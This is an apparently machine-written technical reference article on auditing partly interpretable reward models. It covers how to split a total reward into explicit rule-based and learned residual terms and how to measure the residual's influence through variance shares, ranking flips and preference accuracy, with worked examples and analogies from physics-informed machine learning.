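# Auditing the learned residual in partly interpretable reward models

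## What a partly interpretable reward is

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making the high-scoring behavior more likely. The scores come from a reward function, which takes a situation and an action and returns a number. Some reward functions are short programs that a person wrote and can read. Others are neural networks fitted to human judgments, and no one can tell from a network's weights which behavior it will score highly. A partly interpretable reward combines a readable part and an opaque part into the one number the system trains on.

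Whether the trained system then behaves strangely or well, its designer cannot immediately tell which part of the reward is responsible. Learned rewards need auditing because they can reward things that merely accompany what people want, as Michaud, Gleave and Russell argued in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). In their example, a driving system learns from human drivers to reward braking when the dashboard brake indicator is lit. The indicator lights up whenever a human brakes, so the mistake never shows up in the training data. If that learned reward were combined with sensible hand-written traffic rules, the total would still look reasonable.

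### Policies and learned rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A robot's policy maps the positions of its arm and of nearby objects to motor commands. A language model is also a policy, where the situation is a prompt x, the action is a response y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model generates y given x. The model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and π(y|x) is the product of the tokens' probabilities.

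Some responses are easy to score with a verifier, a program that checks a response and returns pass or fail. For example, it might compare a calculation's result with the known answer or run code against tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the word for learned judges, but below it always means a program.

Nobody has a program that checks whether an explanation is clear or an apology tactful. For qualities like these, developers train a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. The usual build, according to Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. The training data are comparisons: a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of choice from 1952,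 connects the picks to scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

Here r(x,y) is the score of response y. Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers y₁. If y₁ scores 1 higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores 3 higher, about 95%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming a noisy judge. Each response has a true worth r, and the judge perceives that worth plus a random error and picks the response that seems better. The exact formula follows if the errors are independent draws from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the choices people made.

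Only the difference between the two scores matters in this formula. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, even if the scores for other prompts stay the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that a shift that depends only on the prompt also leaves the best policy unchanged under the training objective described next. A score of 7 therefore has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

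### What training does with the reward

Developers rarely let a language model chase reward freely. They keep a copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, the reference policy π_ref, and charge the policy in training for moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it saw in training, and a policy without the charge tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Training therefore looks for the policy π with the highest value of

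(average of R_tot(x,y) under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R_tot is the total reward used to train the policy π. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that π produces. It is zero when π and the reference policy π_ref are identical, and it grows as π favors responses that π_ref rarely produces. The positive number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

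This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R_tot(x,y)/β)

In words: take each response's reference probability, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling divides by Z(x), the sum of all those products for the prompt. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, has a proof that needs almost no machinery. Substituting the formula for π* into the objective and rearranging turns the objective into

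β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The left-hand term does not depend on π. The divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with ordinary calculus and writes it as an exponential tilt of the starting policy.

If one response to a prompt scores 1 point of reward higher than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A large β therefore keeps the policy close to the reference, while a β near zero puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring response the reference policy could produce, however rare it was. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, with β as the temperature. According to Dymetman, control theorists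 had it by 2005 to 2007, and people working on language models largely rediscovered it.

Training runs only approximate π*. Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write, which no one can compute, so training algorithms take many small steps on sampled responses instead. The formula describes the policy that training pushes the model toward. The policy a run produces, called the optimized policy, may not reach it.

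### Two terms in one reward

When the readable and opaque parts of a reward simply add up, the total is

R_tot = R_exp + R_res

The explicit term R_exp is everything built from components that a designer specified and can read: rules, verifiers, and weighted features. The residual R_res is the learned, opaque part. It is still called the residual when it came first and the designer added the rules afterwards. The formula for π* contains the exponential of the two terms' sum, which is a product, so each term multiplies a response's reference probability by a separate factor, exp(R_exp/β) for the explicit term and exp(R_res/β) for the residual.

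In robotics, the interpretable part is usually a designer's rough formula, such as the negative sum of the distance from the gripper to the object and the distance from the object to its target. A network trained on human comparisons then adds an offset wherever the formula disagrees with those comparisons. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) build their rewards this way in *Residual Reward Models*.

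Language-model developers have also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a learned reward model and adding an explicit term to correct it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, adds a weighted sum of readable features to a reward model trained on helpfulness. One of these features is the probability that a response contains judgmental language.

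A verifier can also make the main decision, with a reward model making the finer distinctions. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), the verifier sorts responses into passes and failures, and the reward model ranks them within each group. The total reward is no longer a plain sum of two independent scores, but one can still define the residual as the total minus the verifier's verdict.

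Recent systems mix these patterns. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the language model of the same name, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following; learned judges for science questions; and a reward model for open-ended tasks. Responses with fabricated citations get zero reward, regardless of the reward model's score.

Designers accept an opaque term mostly because the readable one misses too much. Tao and colleagues collected answers from three language models to 250 mathematics problems chosen because their answers are hard to check mechanically. One strict rule-based checker accepted only 0.3% of the wrong answers, but it also recognized only 10.1% of the correct ones. The best of the three rule-based checkers accepted no wrong answers but still missed nearly a third of the correct ones. A reward model with a lenient threshold recognized 91.7%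 of the correct answers but also accepted 46.4% of the wrong ones. Adding a residual involves roughly the same tradeoff, since it widens coverage but also gives credit to things that do not deserve it.

A more basic difficulty in robotics is that, as Cao and colleagues point out, there may be no sensor outside the laboratory for the quantities a hand-written formula needs. But a person can still watch two attempts and say which went better.

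Learned terms also have problems, so designers keep the rules as well. In one of the experiments of Mu and colleagues, some annotators who ranked responses about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Removing such a preference from a reward model usually requires collecting or relabeling data, while a rule can simply be edited.

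### What a share of the reward can mean

Suppose someone asks how much of the reward is residual. The standard way to put a number on it is the variance share:

variance share of the residual = Cov(R_res, R_tot) / Var(R_tot)

Var(R_tot) measures how much the total reward varies over a stated distribution of responses, and Cov(R_res, R_tot) measures how much the residual varies with the total. The distribution is part of the definition because the same reward can have quite different shares on different sets of responses. The explicit term's share is defined the same way, and the two shares add up to 1 because the covariances of the parts with the total sum to the variance of the total.

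The measure comes from economics. Shorrocks (1982), in *Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components*, asked how much of household income inequality to attribute to earnings, investments and transfer payments. He set out principles for a fair attribution. Urban (2022), in *Two classical decompositions of the Gini index by income sources*, recounts how he showed that only the covariance rule satisfies them all. The algebra applies unchanged to rewards. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) starts from the same identity to divide up the output of an opaque model.

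A term that gives every response the same score has a share of zero. Shares can also be negative, because the rule gives each term its own variance plus half of the overlap between the two. For example, suppose the explicit rules tend to give low scores to responses that the learned residual scores highly, with Var(R_exp) = 4, Var(R_res) = 1 and a covariance of −1.5. The total then has variance 4 + 1 − 3 = 2. The residual's covariance with the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so its share is −25% and the explicit term's is 125%. Some statisticians count such results against the equal split, as *Decomposition of Explained Variation in the Linear Mixed Model* (2022) notes. A share also doesn't measure the effect of removing a term. Removing the residual in this example would double the variance of the reward, from 2 to 4.

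A larger problem is that people use the word "share" for three separate questions. The variance share measures only how much of the variation in the score comes from the residual, which is one of the three.

The residual's contribution to the training signal depends on how it affects advantages, which measure how much better a response scored than a baseline. Training algorithms act on these rather than on raw rewards. In GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all rewards in the group are equal, the advantages are zero and the reward does not change the policy, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. If every response in a group fails the verifier, the explicit term is the same for all of them and cancels, so the residual alone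 determines which responses training encourages. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, because it enlarges differences of a hundredth of a point until they are as large as the difference between pass and fail would have been. Simpler algorithms do not rescale in this way, and for one of them, REINFORCE, *MMR1* (2025) proves that the guaranteed improvement from a prompt grows in proportion to the variance of its rewards.

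Most people want to know how much of the behavior comes from the residual, meaning what the optimized policy would do differently without it. Scores are a poor guide to this. A residual that adds a different constant to each prompt can account for most of the variance over a mixed set of prompts, but by the result of Rafailov and colleagues it does not change the best policy. Scores can also be wrong with little effect on behavior. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world where an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square. The network had in effect learned to check whether a goal was still visible, and when they added a second goal it output roughly 0 at the moments that deserved a 1. Policies trained on this faulty reward still did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. The network in that experiment was the whole reward, so the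 result applies to a residual only by analogy, but it is hard to see why a smaller learned term would behave differently.

### Four responses to one prompt

A small example is enough to calculate all three kinds of share by hand. It has one prompt, to which the policy can give only four responses. The figures are this reference's own and don't come from a trained model.

| Response | Reference probability | R_exp | R_res | R_tot |
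|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.199 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The explicit term is a verifier, and only B passes it. The residual is a reward model that gives A, B and C equal scores and gives D three points. D might be a correct answer in a format that the verifier cannot parse, or a wrong answer with a style that the reward model overrates; the numbers are the same either way. On average, D appears once in every thousand responses drawn from the reference policy.

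## Fixing where the explicit term ends and the residual begins

If one of D's three points moved from the R_res column of that table to the R_exp column, R_tot would stay the same. The same trick works on any reward. Take any function g of the prompt and the response, add it to one term and subtract it from the other:

R_tot = (R_exp + g) + (R_res − g)

The policy trains on the sum, so it learns the same behavior whatever g is, but the residual's share of the reward can change a great deal.

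The rules are in one file and the network's weights are in another, so a developer can tell from the code what can be switched off. But the code doesn't show how much of the reward only the network could have supplied, because a network can learn things that the rules also express. For instance, if the people who compared responses for Mu and colleagues disliked judgmental language, the reward model may have already penalized it before the rule was added.

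### One reward with a residual of 32% or 4%

Suppose a designer's checklist gives each response a score φ for citing its sources, and a network has learned to reward a second quality ψ, thoroughness, which the checklist leaves out. Both have a variance of 1 over some fixed set of responses. Thorough responses tend to cite sources, so the correlation between the two is 0.8. The total reward is

R_tot = φ + 0.5ψ

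and its variance is 1 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.05.

With the weight on φ fixed at 1, as the designer wrote it, the residual is 0.5ψ. Its covariance with the total is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 = 0.65, so its share of the total variance is 0.65/2.05, or about 32%.

Now suppose an auditor refits the weight to make the residual as small as possible, using ordinary least-squares regression of R_tot on φ. The new weight is Cov(φ, R_tot)/Var(φ) = 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, and the residual becomes 0.5ψ − 0.4φ. This residual is uncorrelated with φ and has a variance of 0.09, which is 0.09/2.05, or about 4%, of the variance of R_tot.

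Both numbers are correct. Because thorough responses usually cite sources, refitting counts most of the reward for thoroughness as extra reward for citing sources. At weight w, the residual's share is 1 − 0.68w, which is 100% at w = 0, zero at about w = 1.46, and −37% at w = 2. The residual still varies even when its share is zero. Anyone who wants to report a low share can choose a weight that produces one.

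The choice also affects the result of removing the residual, which leaves φ before the refit and 1.4φ after it. By the formula for π*, training on 1.4φ has the same effect as training on φ with β divided by 1.4, so the policy trained without the residual would favor citations more strongly after the refit.

The refitted weight holds only for the responses used in the refit. Suppose training reduces the correlation between the two qualities to zero while their variances stay at 1. The residual 0.5ψ then has a share of 20%, and 0.5ψ − 0.4φ has −12%. Refitting on the new responses would return the weight to 1.

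### The smallest learned term that fits

Engineers ran into this ambiguity when they began adding neural networks to physical equations, a practice within physics-informed machine learning. The explicit part is an equation with a few unknown constants, such as the stiffness of a spring. The network supplies effects that the equation omits, such as friction. *Orthogonal-by-construction augmentation of physics-based input-output models* (Györök, Schoukens and colleagues, 2025) gives a very simple example. The true output is θ*x, the equation predicts θx, and the network adds Wx, so every pair of θ and W that sums to θ* fits the data perfectly. The constant θ can therefore take any value, including physically absurd ones.

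APHYNITY, a method that Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, introduced, removes the ambiguity by making the network's contribution as small as possible. The method applies to a system whose state X changes at a rate F(X). That rate is the sum of F_p, which comes from a family of equations that the modeler chose in advance, and F_a, which the network supplies. Training looks for

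the smallest ‖F_a‖ such that dX/dt = F_p(X) + F_a(X) on every observed trajectory

The norm ‖F_a‖ measures the size of the network's output over the states in the training data. Exact equality is hard to enforce, so Yin and colleagues minimize ‖F_a‖ + λ × (forecast error) and raise λ as training goes on.

Substituting F_a = F − F_p turns this into finding the member of the family closest to F. A solution always exists if every function has at least one closest member (the family is then called proximinal), and it is unique if every function has exactly one (the family is then a Chebyshev set). Under the usual squared-distance norm, every closed convex family is a Chebyshev set, and the weighted sums of a fixed list of reward features form such a family. Allowing only whole-number weights removes the guarantee of uniqueness, because if the best-fitting weight were 1.5, then 1 and 2 would be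 equally close. Even when F_p is unique, its weights are not if two features on the list duplicate each other.

Yin and colleagues tested APHYNITY on simulations whose true constants they knew: two substances that react while they diffuse, a damped wave and a damped pendulum. In each case they paired the network with an equation that omitted the reaction or the damping, and then with a complete one. They compared APHYNITY with plain joint training, in which the equation and the network fit the data together. Forecast errors here are logarithms, so more negative values are better.

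| System and equation | Forecast error, joint training | Forecast error, smallest norm | Error in constants, joint training | Error in constants, smallest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction-diffusion, incomplete | −4.56 | −5.10 | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| Reaction-diffusion, complete | −8.04 | −9.35 | 25.4% | 0.096% |
| Wave, incomplete | −3.90 | −4.64 | 0.51% | 0.31% |
| Wave, complete | −5.96 | −6.09 | 0.71% | 0.70% |
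| Pendulum, incomplete | −7.02 | −7.86 | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Pendulum, complete | −7.60 | −8.31 | 4.65% | 0.39% |

For the incomplete reaction-diffusion equation, the paper's main text gives 6.39%, but its table gives 8.4%. The norm penalty improved every forecast, though in some rows the gain was smaller than the spread between runs. So on these systems, at least, making the split unique did not reduce accuracy.

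When the reaction-diffusion equation is complete, the network has nothing to add. Fitted without a network, the equation recovered its constants to within 0.17%. Plain joint training raised that error to 25.4%, yet its forecasts were nearly as good as those of the true equation. The true equation scored −8.81 because the simulation and the forecasts used different numerical solvers. This case should worry an auditor because the forecasts alone gave little reason to doubt the constants.

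In the citation example, the smallest-norm rule gives φ a weight of 1.4. The rule assigns to the explicit term everything that term can reproduce. This convention is right for measuring the part of the reward that no reweighting of the rules could reproduce, but wrong for finding out what the rules do at the weights the designer gave them.

### Fitting the explicit term first

A simpler way to keep the network from learning what the rules should capture is to fix the rules before training the network. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), does this for image classifiers. They start with an existing network and a list of readable concepts, such as "stripes". For each concept, they train a linear classifier to distinguish the network's internal representations of images with the concept from those without it, which yields a direction that represents the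 concept. They fit a sparse linear model that predicts the label from an image's concept scores, and freeze it. They then fit the residual, a second linear model that takes the whole representation as input and corrects the frozen model's predictions. Anyone can later remove the residual without changing the concept weights.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the original network was 70.1% accurate. Using the concepts alone reduced accuracy to 52.0%, and adding the residual raised it to 68.0%. On a set of skin-lesion images, eight medical concepts without a residual did almost as well as the original network, with an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.963 (AUROC measures how well a model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones). The readable version therefore loses a lot of accuracy when the concepts are poor, and the residual recovers most of the loss.

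The length of the concept list also affects how much the residual contributes. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced the 170 labeled concepts for CIFAR-100 with 527 derived from text descriptions, accuracy without a residual rose to 60.0%, and the residual's contribution fell from 16 points to about 9. So a residual can look large simply because the designer thought of few features.

For a reward that scores whole responses, fitting the explicit term first by least squares gives the same weight of 1.4 as the smallest-norm rule, since both regress the total on the features. The two methods can give different results when errors accumulate over time. In the reaction-diffusion experiment of Yin and colleagues, fitting the incomplete equation alone gave constants that were off by 67.6%, because the fit distorted them to make up for the missing reactions. When they fitted the equation together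 with a penalized network, the error was 2.3%.

*Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning* (Liang, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning the remainder after a physics model's prediction takes fewer parameters and less data than learning the whole target from scratch. The proofs assume that the remainder is smoother than the original target. In one example, the target is cos(x) − sin(x) and the physics model supplies cos(x), which leaves −sin(x) to learn and reduces the steepest slope from about 1.41 to 1. This assumption may not hold for rewards. A verifier's verdict jumps from 0 to 1 between nearly identical responses, so subtracting it from a smooth learned score leaves a remainder that is rougher than the score itself.

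Developers who want to train both parts in a single run can get the same protection by blocking gradients, the signals used to update each part of a model. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, call the goal isolation. They imagine a model that recognizes apples from two readable concepts, roundness and size, plus a residual that uses texture. If texture is the easier cue, the residual soon fits the labels and the readable part stops learning. Isolation requires the readable part to be exactly the same whether it is trained alone or trained with the residual, which is then switched off.

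To achieve this, Barbiero and colleagues train the readable part F on its own error, and they train the residual r on the error of

sg[F] + r

where sg, for "stop-gradient", means that the calculation uses F's output but sends no correction back to F. The readable weights then follow the path they would have followed without any residual. If the auditor's question is how much the network adds to the best reward that the rules could provide alone, this is the natural split.

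Barbiero and colleagues also discuss a stricter property called consistency, which requires that changing a concept changes the full model's output by exactly as much as it changes the readable part's. A reward model that reads the raw text is unlikely to have this property, because deleting a judgmental sentence, for example, changes both the rule's feature and the text that the reward model scores.

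### Keeping the designer's numbers

In the robot rewards of Cao and colleagues, the designer writes the formula instead of fitting it, so the explicit weights stay at the values they chose. A looser version lets the weights change but penalizes how far they move from those values.

Hassaballa and Lazar (2026), in *PE-MHL*, show why some restraint is necessary. They fitted a noisy curve with the sum of a cubic polynomial, which stood in for the physics, and a small neural network. When they trained both on the total error alone, the two branches became inverses of each other. The sum followed the data, but neither branch meant anything by itself. They then fitted the polynomial first, recorded its coefficients θ_first, and added the penalty

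λ · ‖θ − θ_first‖²

to the joint training. With this anchor, the polynomial kept its shape and the network learned mostly the remaining error.

An anchor's usefulness depends on how accurate its values are. Györök and colleagues tested anchors on a simulated mass on a spring with friction, starting from rough guesses for the constants. Strong anchors kept the constants close to those guesses, even where the guesses were wrong. Models with weak anchors sometimes predicted better, but their constants drifted far from the true values. If the network is flexible enough to fit anything, the anchor alone determines the explicit term's final weights, because moving them away from the anchor values adds a penalty without improving accuracy.

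This is less of a drawback for a reward than it sounds, because the weight on a safety rule is often a decision, unlike the stiffness of a spring, which is a fact that a guess can get wrong. Step 3.5 Flash's developers, for example, chose to give fabricated citations zero reward. An auditor who wants to know what would change if someone deleted the learned term should leave such numbers as they are.

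### Orthogonal projection

Two terms are orthogonal on a set of responses if their products add up to zero over the set. If each term also averages zero, this means that they are uncorrelated. An auditor can make any residual orthogonal to the explicit features without retraining anything. Put the features in a matrix Φ, with one row per response and one column per feature, and the residual's scores in a vector f. Regressing f on the features gives the weights

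a = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀf

The auditor then adds the regression coefficients a to the explicit weights and subtracts Φa from the residual. In the citation example, f is 0.5ψ, the regression gives a = 0.4, and the weight on φ goes from 1 to 1.4. The total is unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. The shares also become easier to read, because uncorrelated terms cannot have negative shares.

Engineers more often impose orthogonality during training. *Physics-Guided Neural Networks for Feedforward Control* (2022) penalizes only the part of the network's output that the physics model could also have produced, whereas APHYNITY penalizes the norm of the entire output.

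Györök, Hoekstra and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal projection-based regularization for efficient model augmentation*, extended this penalty and applied it to a simulated model car. The physics model alone had a test error of 37.91%. Adding a network while holding the physical constants at their initial values reduced the error to 3.61%, and fitting the constants and the network together reduced it to 3.45%. The orthogonality penalty lowered it further to 3.00%, so the cleaner split was also more accurate here. A network with no physics in it had an error of 2.12%, so keeping a readable part added about 0.9 percentage points to the error.

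With a penalty, the developer must tune its strength. The orthogonal-by-construction method of Györök, Schoukens and colleagues avoids this by subtracting Φa inside the model, so the network's contribution is orthogonal to the features at every step of training. *Beyond PINNs* (2026) describes a similar design for solving differential equations, in which the program computes the explicit part exactly and trains only the network.

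To test their construction, Györök and colleagues generated data from a cubic curve and gave the explicit model every term except the constant and the squared one. With some noise in the data, the standard and orthogonal versions had nearly equal test errors (0.00059 and 0.00054). The error in the explicit constants was 0.1952 for the standard version and 0.0089 for the orthogonal one, so predictive accuracy was again almost no help in identifying which model had the right constants.

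That success depended on the inputs being symmetric around zero, which makes the squared term uncorrelated with the explicit ones. When Györök and colleagues centered the inputs on −0.01, the constants converged to slightly wrong values, and more data did not help. In their theory, the error in the noiseless case equals the coefficients from regressing the missing part on the explicit features. In the citation example, this is the 0.4 by which the refitted weight exceeds the original. Orthogonality gives a unique answer on any suitable data, but it recovers the original weights only if what the rules omit is uncorrelated with what they include.

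Reward features are often selected automatically from a long list by penalizing the absolute size of their weights, which drives most weights to zero and shrinks the rest. Richter and Kilbertus (2026) prove in *OrthoReg* that this shrinkage can push readable structure into the network, even when the network has a norm penalty too. For example, if the target is exactly φ₁ + φ₂, with the two features orthogonal and of unit size, their formula with a norm penalty of 1 and a weight penalty of 0.5 gives each feature a weight of only 0.5. The network then relearns a quarter of each feature, although the two features could have explained the whole target. An auditor who selects features this way should refit the chosen ones without the weight penalty before calling the remainder a residual.

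Richter and Kilbertus instead penalize the overlap between the network and every feature on the list. They tested this on a pendulum with forces that the list could not express. Compared with the norm penalty, it identified the correct terms of the equation far more reliably and reduced the error in predicted rates of change under unfamiliar conditions more than a hundredfold. But the error in predicted trajectories under familiar conditions rose about twelvefold. They also report that the benefits shrink when the missing effects are closely entangled with the listed features, and a correlation of 0.8 looks like such a case.

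Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, accept an even greater loss of accuracy to keep the learned term from hiding bad physics. They build a term that cannot reproduce the physical model's output on chosen test inputs. For a pendulum under moderate force, adding this term cut the mismatch on new data from 12.45% to 6.25%. Under a large force, the simplified physics broke down, and the mismatch stayed near 90% with or without the learned term. Kuang and Lin count that failure as a benefit because it exposes the faulty equation. A reward designer might want such failures during testing, when a bad rule should be easy to notice, but would hardly want them in a deployed system.

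### Differences that leave behavior unchanged

Whichever split the auditor picks, parts of each term can vary widely without affecting the best policy, and the auditor must remove these parts before comparing the terms. The simplest such part is the prompt-only shift in Rafailov and colleagues' result. Suppose the residual gives 5 points to every response to a coding prompt and none to any other response. Half the prompts are about coding, and a verifier passes half the responses to each prompt, giving each of those 1 point. The verifier's variance is 0.25 and the residual's is 6.25, so the residual accounts for 96% of the total variance even though only the verifier affects what the policy learns to prefer.

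The remedy is to subtract from each term its average over the responses to the same prompt. The residual in the example then becomes zero everywhere.

Scores have to be centered within each prompt before refitting. If some topics get high scores from both the checklist and the reward model, the two scores will be correlated across topics even if they are unrelated among responses to the same prompt. A regression on the raw scores would count that correlation toward the explicit term, even though the correlation has no effect on behavior.

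Rewards that arrive step by step, as in robotics or when a model scores each stage of a proof, allow a less obvious change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ does not change which policies are optimal. Here Φ is no longer the feature matrix but a potential, any function that assigns a number to each state. The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later. Over a whole episode, each intermediate state's potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except −Φ at the starting state, provided that Φ is zero when the episode ends. Every course of action from the same start gains or loses the same amount.

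A learned residual of this kind could reward a robot for each centimeter its gripper moves toward a cup and penalize it for each centimeter back. These rewards and penalties would vary a lot from step to step and might speed up learning, but they wouldn't change the best policy. An auditor can remove them by adding up each term over the whole episode, with the same discounting as in training, and then subtracting the average for that starting point (the prompt, for a language model).

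Multiplying the total reward by 2 changes the policy that training aims for, because it has the same effect as halving β. It doesn't change each term's share of the total, since both terms double. Rescaling each term separately to a variance of 1, as is common in statistics, would erase the difference in size that the auditor wants to measure.

### Where the comparison with physics fails

Reinforcement learning steers a policy toward responses that the residual scores too highly, whereas nothing steers a pendulum toward the states where a network is wrong about friction. A controller that plans with a hybrid physics model is closer to the reinforcement learning case, but the experiments described above measured forecasts and constants, not the results of planning. Even the tests under unfamiliar conditions used conditions that the researchers set, not ones that an optimizer had found by searching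 for where the network did worst.

The norm in APHYNITY and the projections are averages over a fixed set of data. In the table of four responses, D has a residual score of 3 and a reference probability of 0.001. The residual's mean square under the reference policy is therefore 0.009, while the explicit term's is 0.3. By the standards of physics, this is a small correction to a good model. But the average is small only because D is rare, and training on this reward is meant to make high-scoring responses more common. A small norm on the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses on which an auditor examines the reward, therefore doesn't bound the residual's effect on the optimized policy.

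Unlike a physicist, who has noisy measurements of an unknown system, an auditor with access to the reward can compute R_tot exactly for any response. The refit therefore has no measurement noise, and repeating it on responses from the trained policy takes little work.

### What to record before measuring

An auditor should record where the explicit term ends and the residual begins before calculating any shares, since changing a single weight moved the residual in the citation example from 32% to 4%. The record should list the features, state whether the explicit weights come from the code or from a refit, and identify the responses and centering used for any refit. It should also state whether the network was trained before, after or together with the explicit term, because unconstrained joint training can make the boundary in the code meaningless.

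The weights in the code are the better default because they define the residual that a developer could delete, and that a test of the trained policy can therefore remove. The record should also give the refitted share as a separate figure, for example "32% with the weights as written, 4% after refitting on the audit distribution". If training let the two terms cancel each other, as in Hassaballa and Lazar's experiment, the record should put the refitted split first and state that reason.

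## Measuring the residual's share on a fixed set of responses

Once the boundary between the two terms has been recorded, an auditor can learn a good deal without training a policy. The auditor needs a fixed set of prompts, several responses to each, and each term's score for every response, centered within each prompt. Computing the scores takes about as much compute as running the reward model once over the set. The results hold only for those responses, and training will move the policy away from them. Most of the published numbers come from image classifiers that pair readable concepts with an opaque channel, so they apply to reward models only by analogy.

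### Variance share

For the table of four responses, the variance share takes a few lines of arithmetic. Under the reference policy, R_exp averages 0.3 and R_res averages 0.003, so

Var(R_exp) = 0.3 − 0.3² = 0.21

Var(R_res) = 0.001 × 3² − 0.003² = 0.008991

Cov(R_exp, R_res) = 0 − 0.3 × 0.003 = −0.0009

The covariance is slightly negative because no response gets points from both terms. The residual's covariance with the total is 0.008991 − 0.0009 = 0.008091. The variance of the total is 0.21 + 0.008991 − 2 × 0.0009 = 0.217191. The residual's share is therefore 0.008091/0.217191, or about 3.7%.

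An auditor of a real model doesn't know the probabilities and has to sample. D has a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 responses from this policy, in which case the estimated share is zero. If D appears once, the estimate is about 7%. A share that depends on rare, high-scoring responses is hard to estimate, so the auditor should list the highest residual scores next to the estimate.

A language model that grades other models' responses can score each response on every criterion of a rubric and then give an overall verdict. A regression then shows how much of the verdict those scores explain. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) calls the R² of this regression schematic adherence and cites values from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. The regression can include squares and products of the criterion scores, so the low values aren't due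 only to assuming a weighted sum. If the verdict were the total reward and the fitted function were the explicit term, the residual's share would be 1 − R², or between 26% and 90% for these judges.

A residual's share of the variance doesn't measure its effect on how responses are ranked. If a residual were simply twice the explicit term, its share would be 67%, yet removing it would leave every ranking the same. Conversely, suppose the explicit term is a verifier that passes half the responses, and the residual is a reward model whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01. The reward model's share is about 0.003%, but it alone determines the order of every pair of responses that get the same verdict, which is half of all pairs.

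### Flipped rankings

The ranking-flip rate counts changes of order directly. The auditor draws two responses to the same prompt, checks which one has the higher R_tot, and checks again with R_exp alone:

flip rate = fraction of pairs in which R_exp and R_tot favor opposite responses

Pairs that tie on R_exp but not on R_tot need a separate count, since there the residual only breaks a tie.

In the four-response example, only the pair of B and D flips. Two random draws produce that pair 0.06% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.001), and the residual breaks a tie (A or C against D) in another 0.14% of pairs drawn this way. If the auditor compared each of the six possible pairs once, one would flip and the residual would break ties in two more. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports how the pairs were drawn.

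The flip rate is less sensitive than the variance share to the choice of split. Refitting the weight in the citation example cut the residual's share from 32% to 4%, but the flip rate stayed the same because φ and 1.4φ rank responses in the same order. If the two qualities follow bell curves, the flip rate equals arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between φ and the total. Here ρ is 1.4/√2.05, or about 0.978, and the flip rate is 6.7%. With several explicit features, a refit can change the flip rate, because it can change the features' relative weights and so the order of the responses.

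The flip rate ignores the size of each reversal. It counts a reversal by a hundredth of a point as much as one by three points, although the larger one changes the best policy far more.

### Preference accuracy without the residual

Neither measure shows whether the residual makes the reward better. For that, the auditor needs human comparisons that the reward model did not see in training, and computes

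accuracy loss = accuracy of R_tot − accuracy of R_exp

Accuracy is the fraction of pairs in which the response the person preferred has the higher score, with half credit for ties.

If there are no ties, every flipped pair either corrects a wrong ranking or spoils a right one. When a fraction p of the flips agree with the person,

accuracy loss = flip rate × (2p − 1)

With a flip rate of 20% and p = 0.55, removing the residual lowers accuracy by only 2 points, even though it changes one ranking in five. A small accuracy loss is therefore weak evidence that the residual is small.

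A large loss doesn't prove that the residual is good, either, because the held-out comparisons usually come from the same kind of annotators as the training data. For example, some of Mu and colleagues' annotators favored the US suicide hotline number. A reward model that learned this preference would do well on held-out comparisons with the same flaw.

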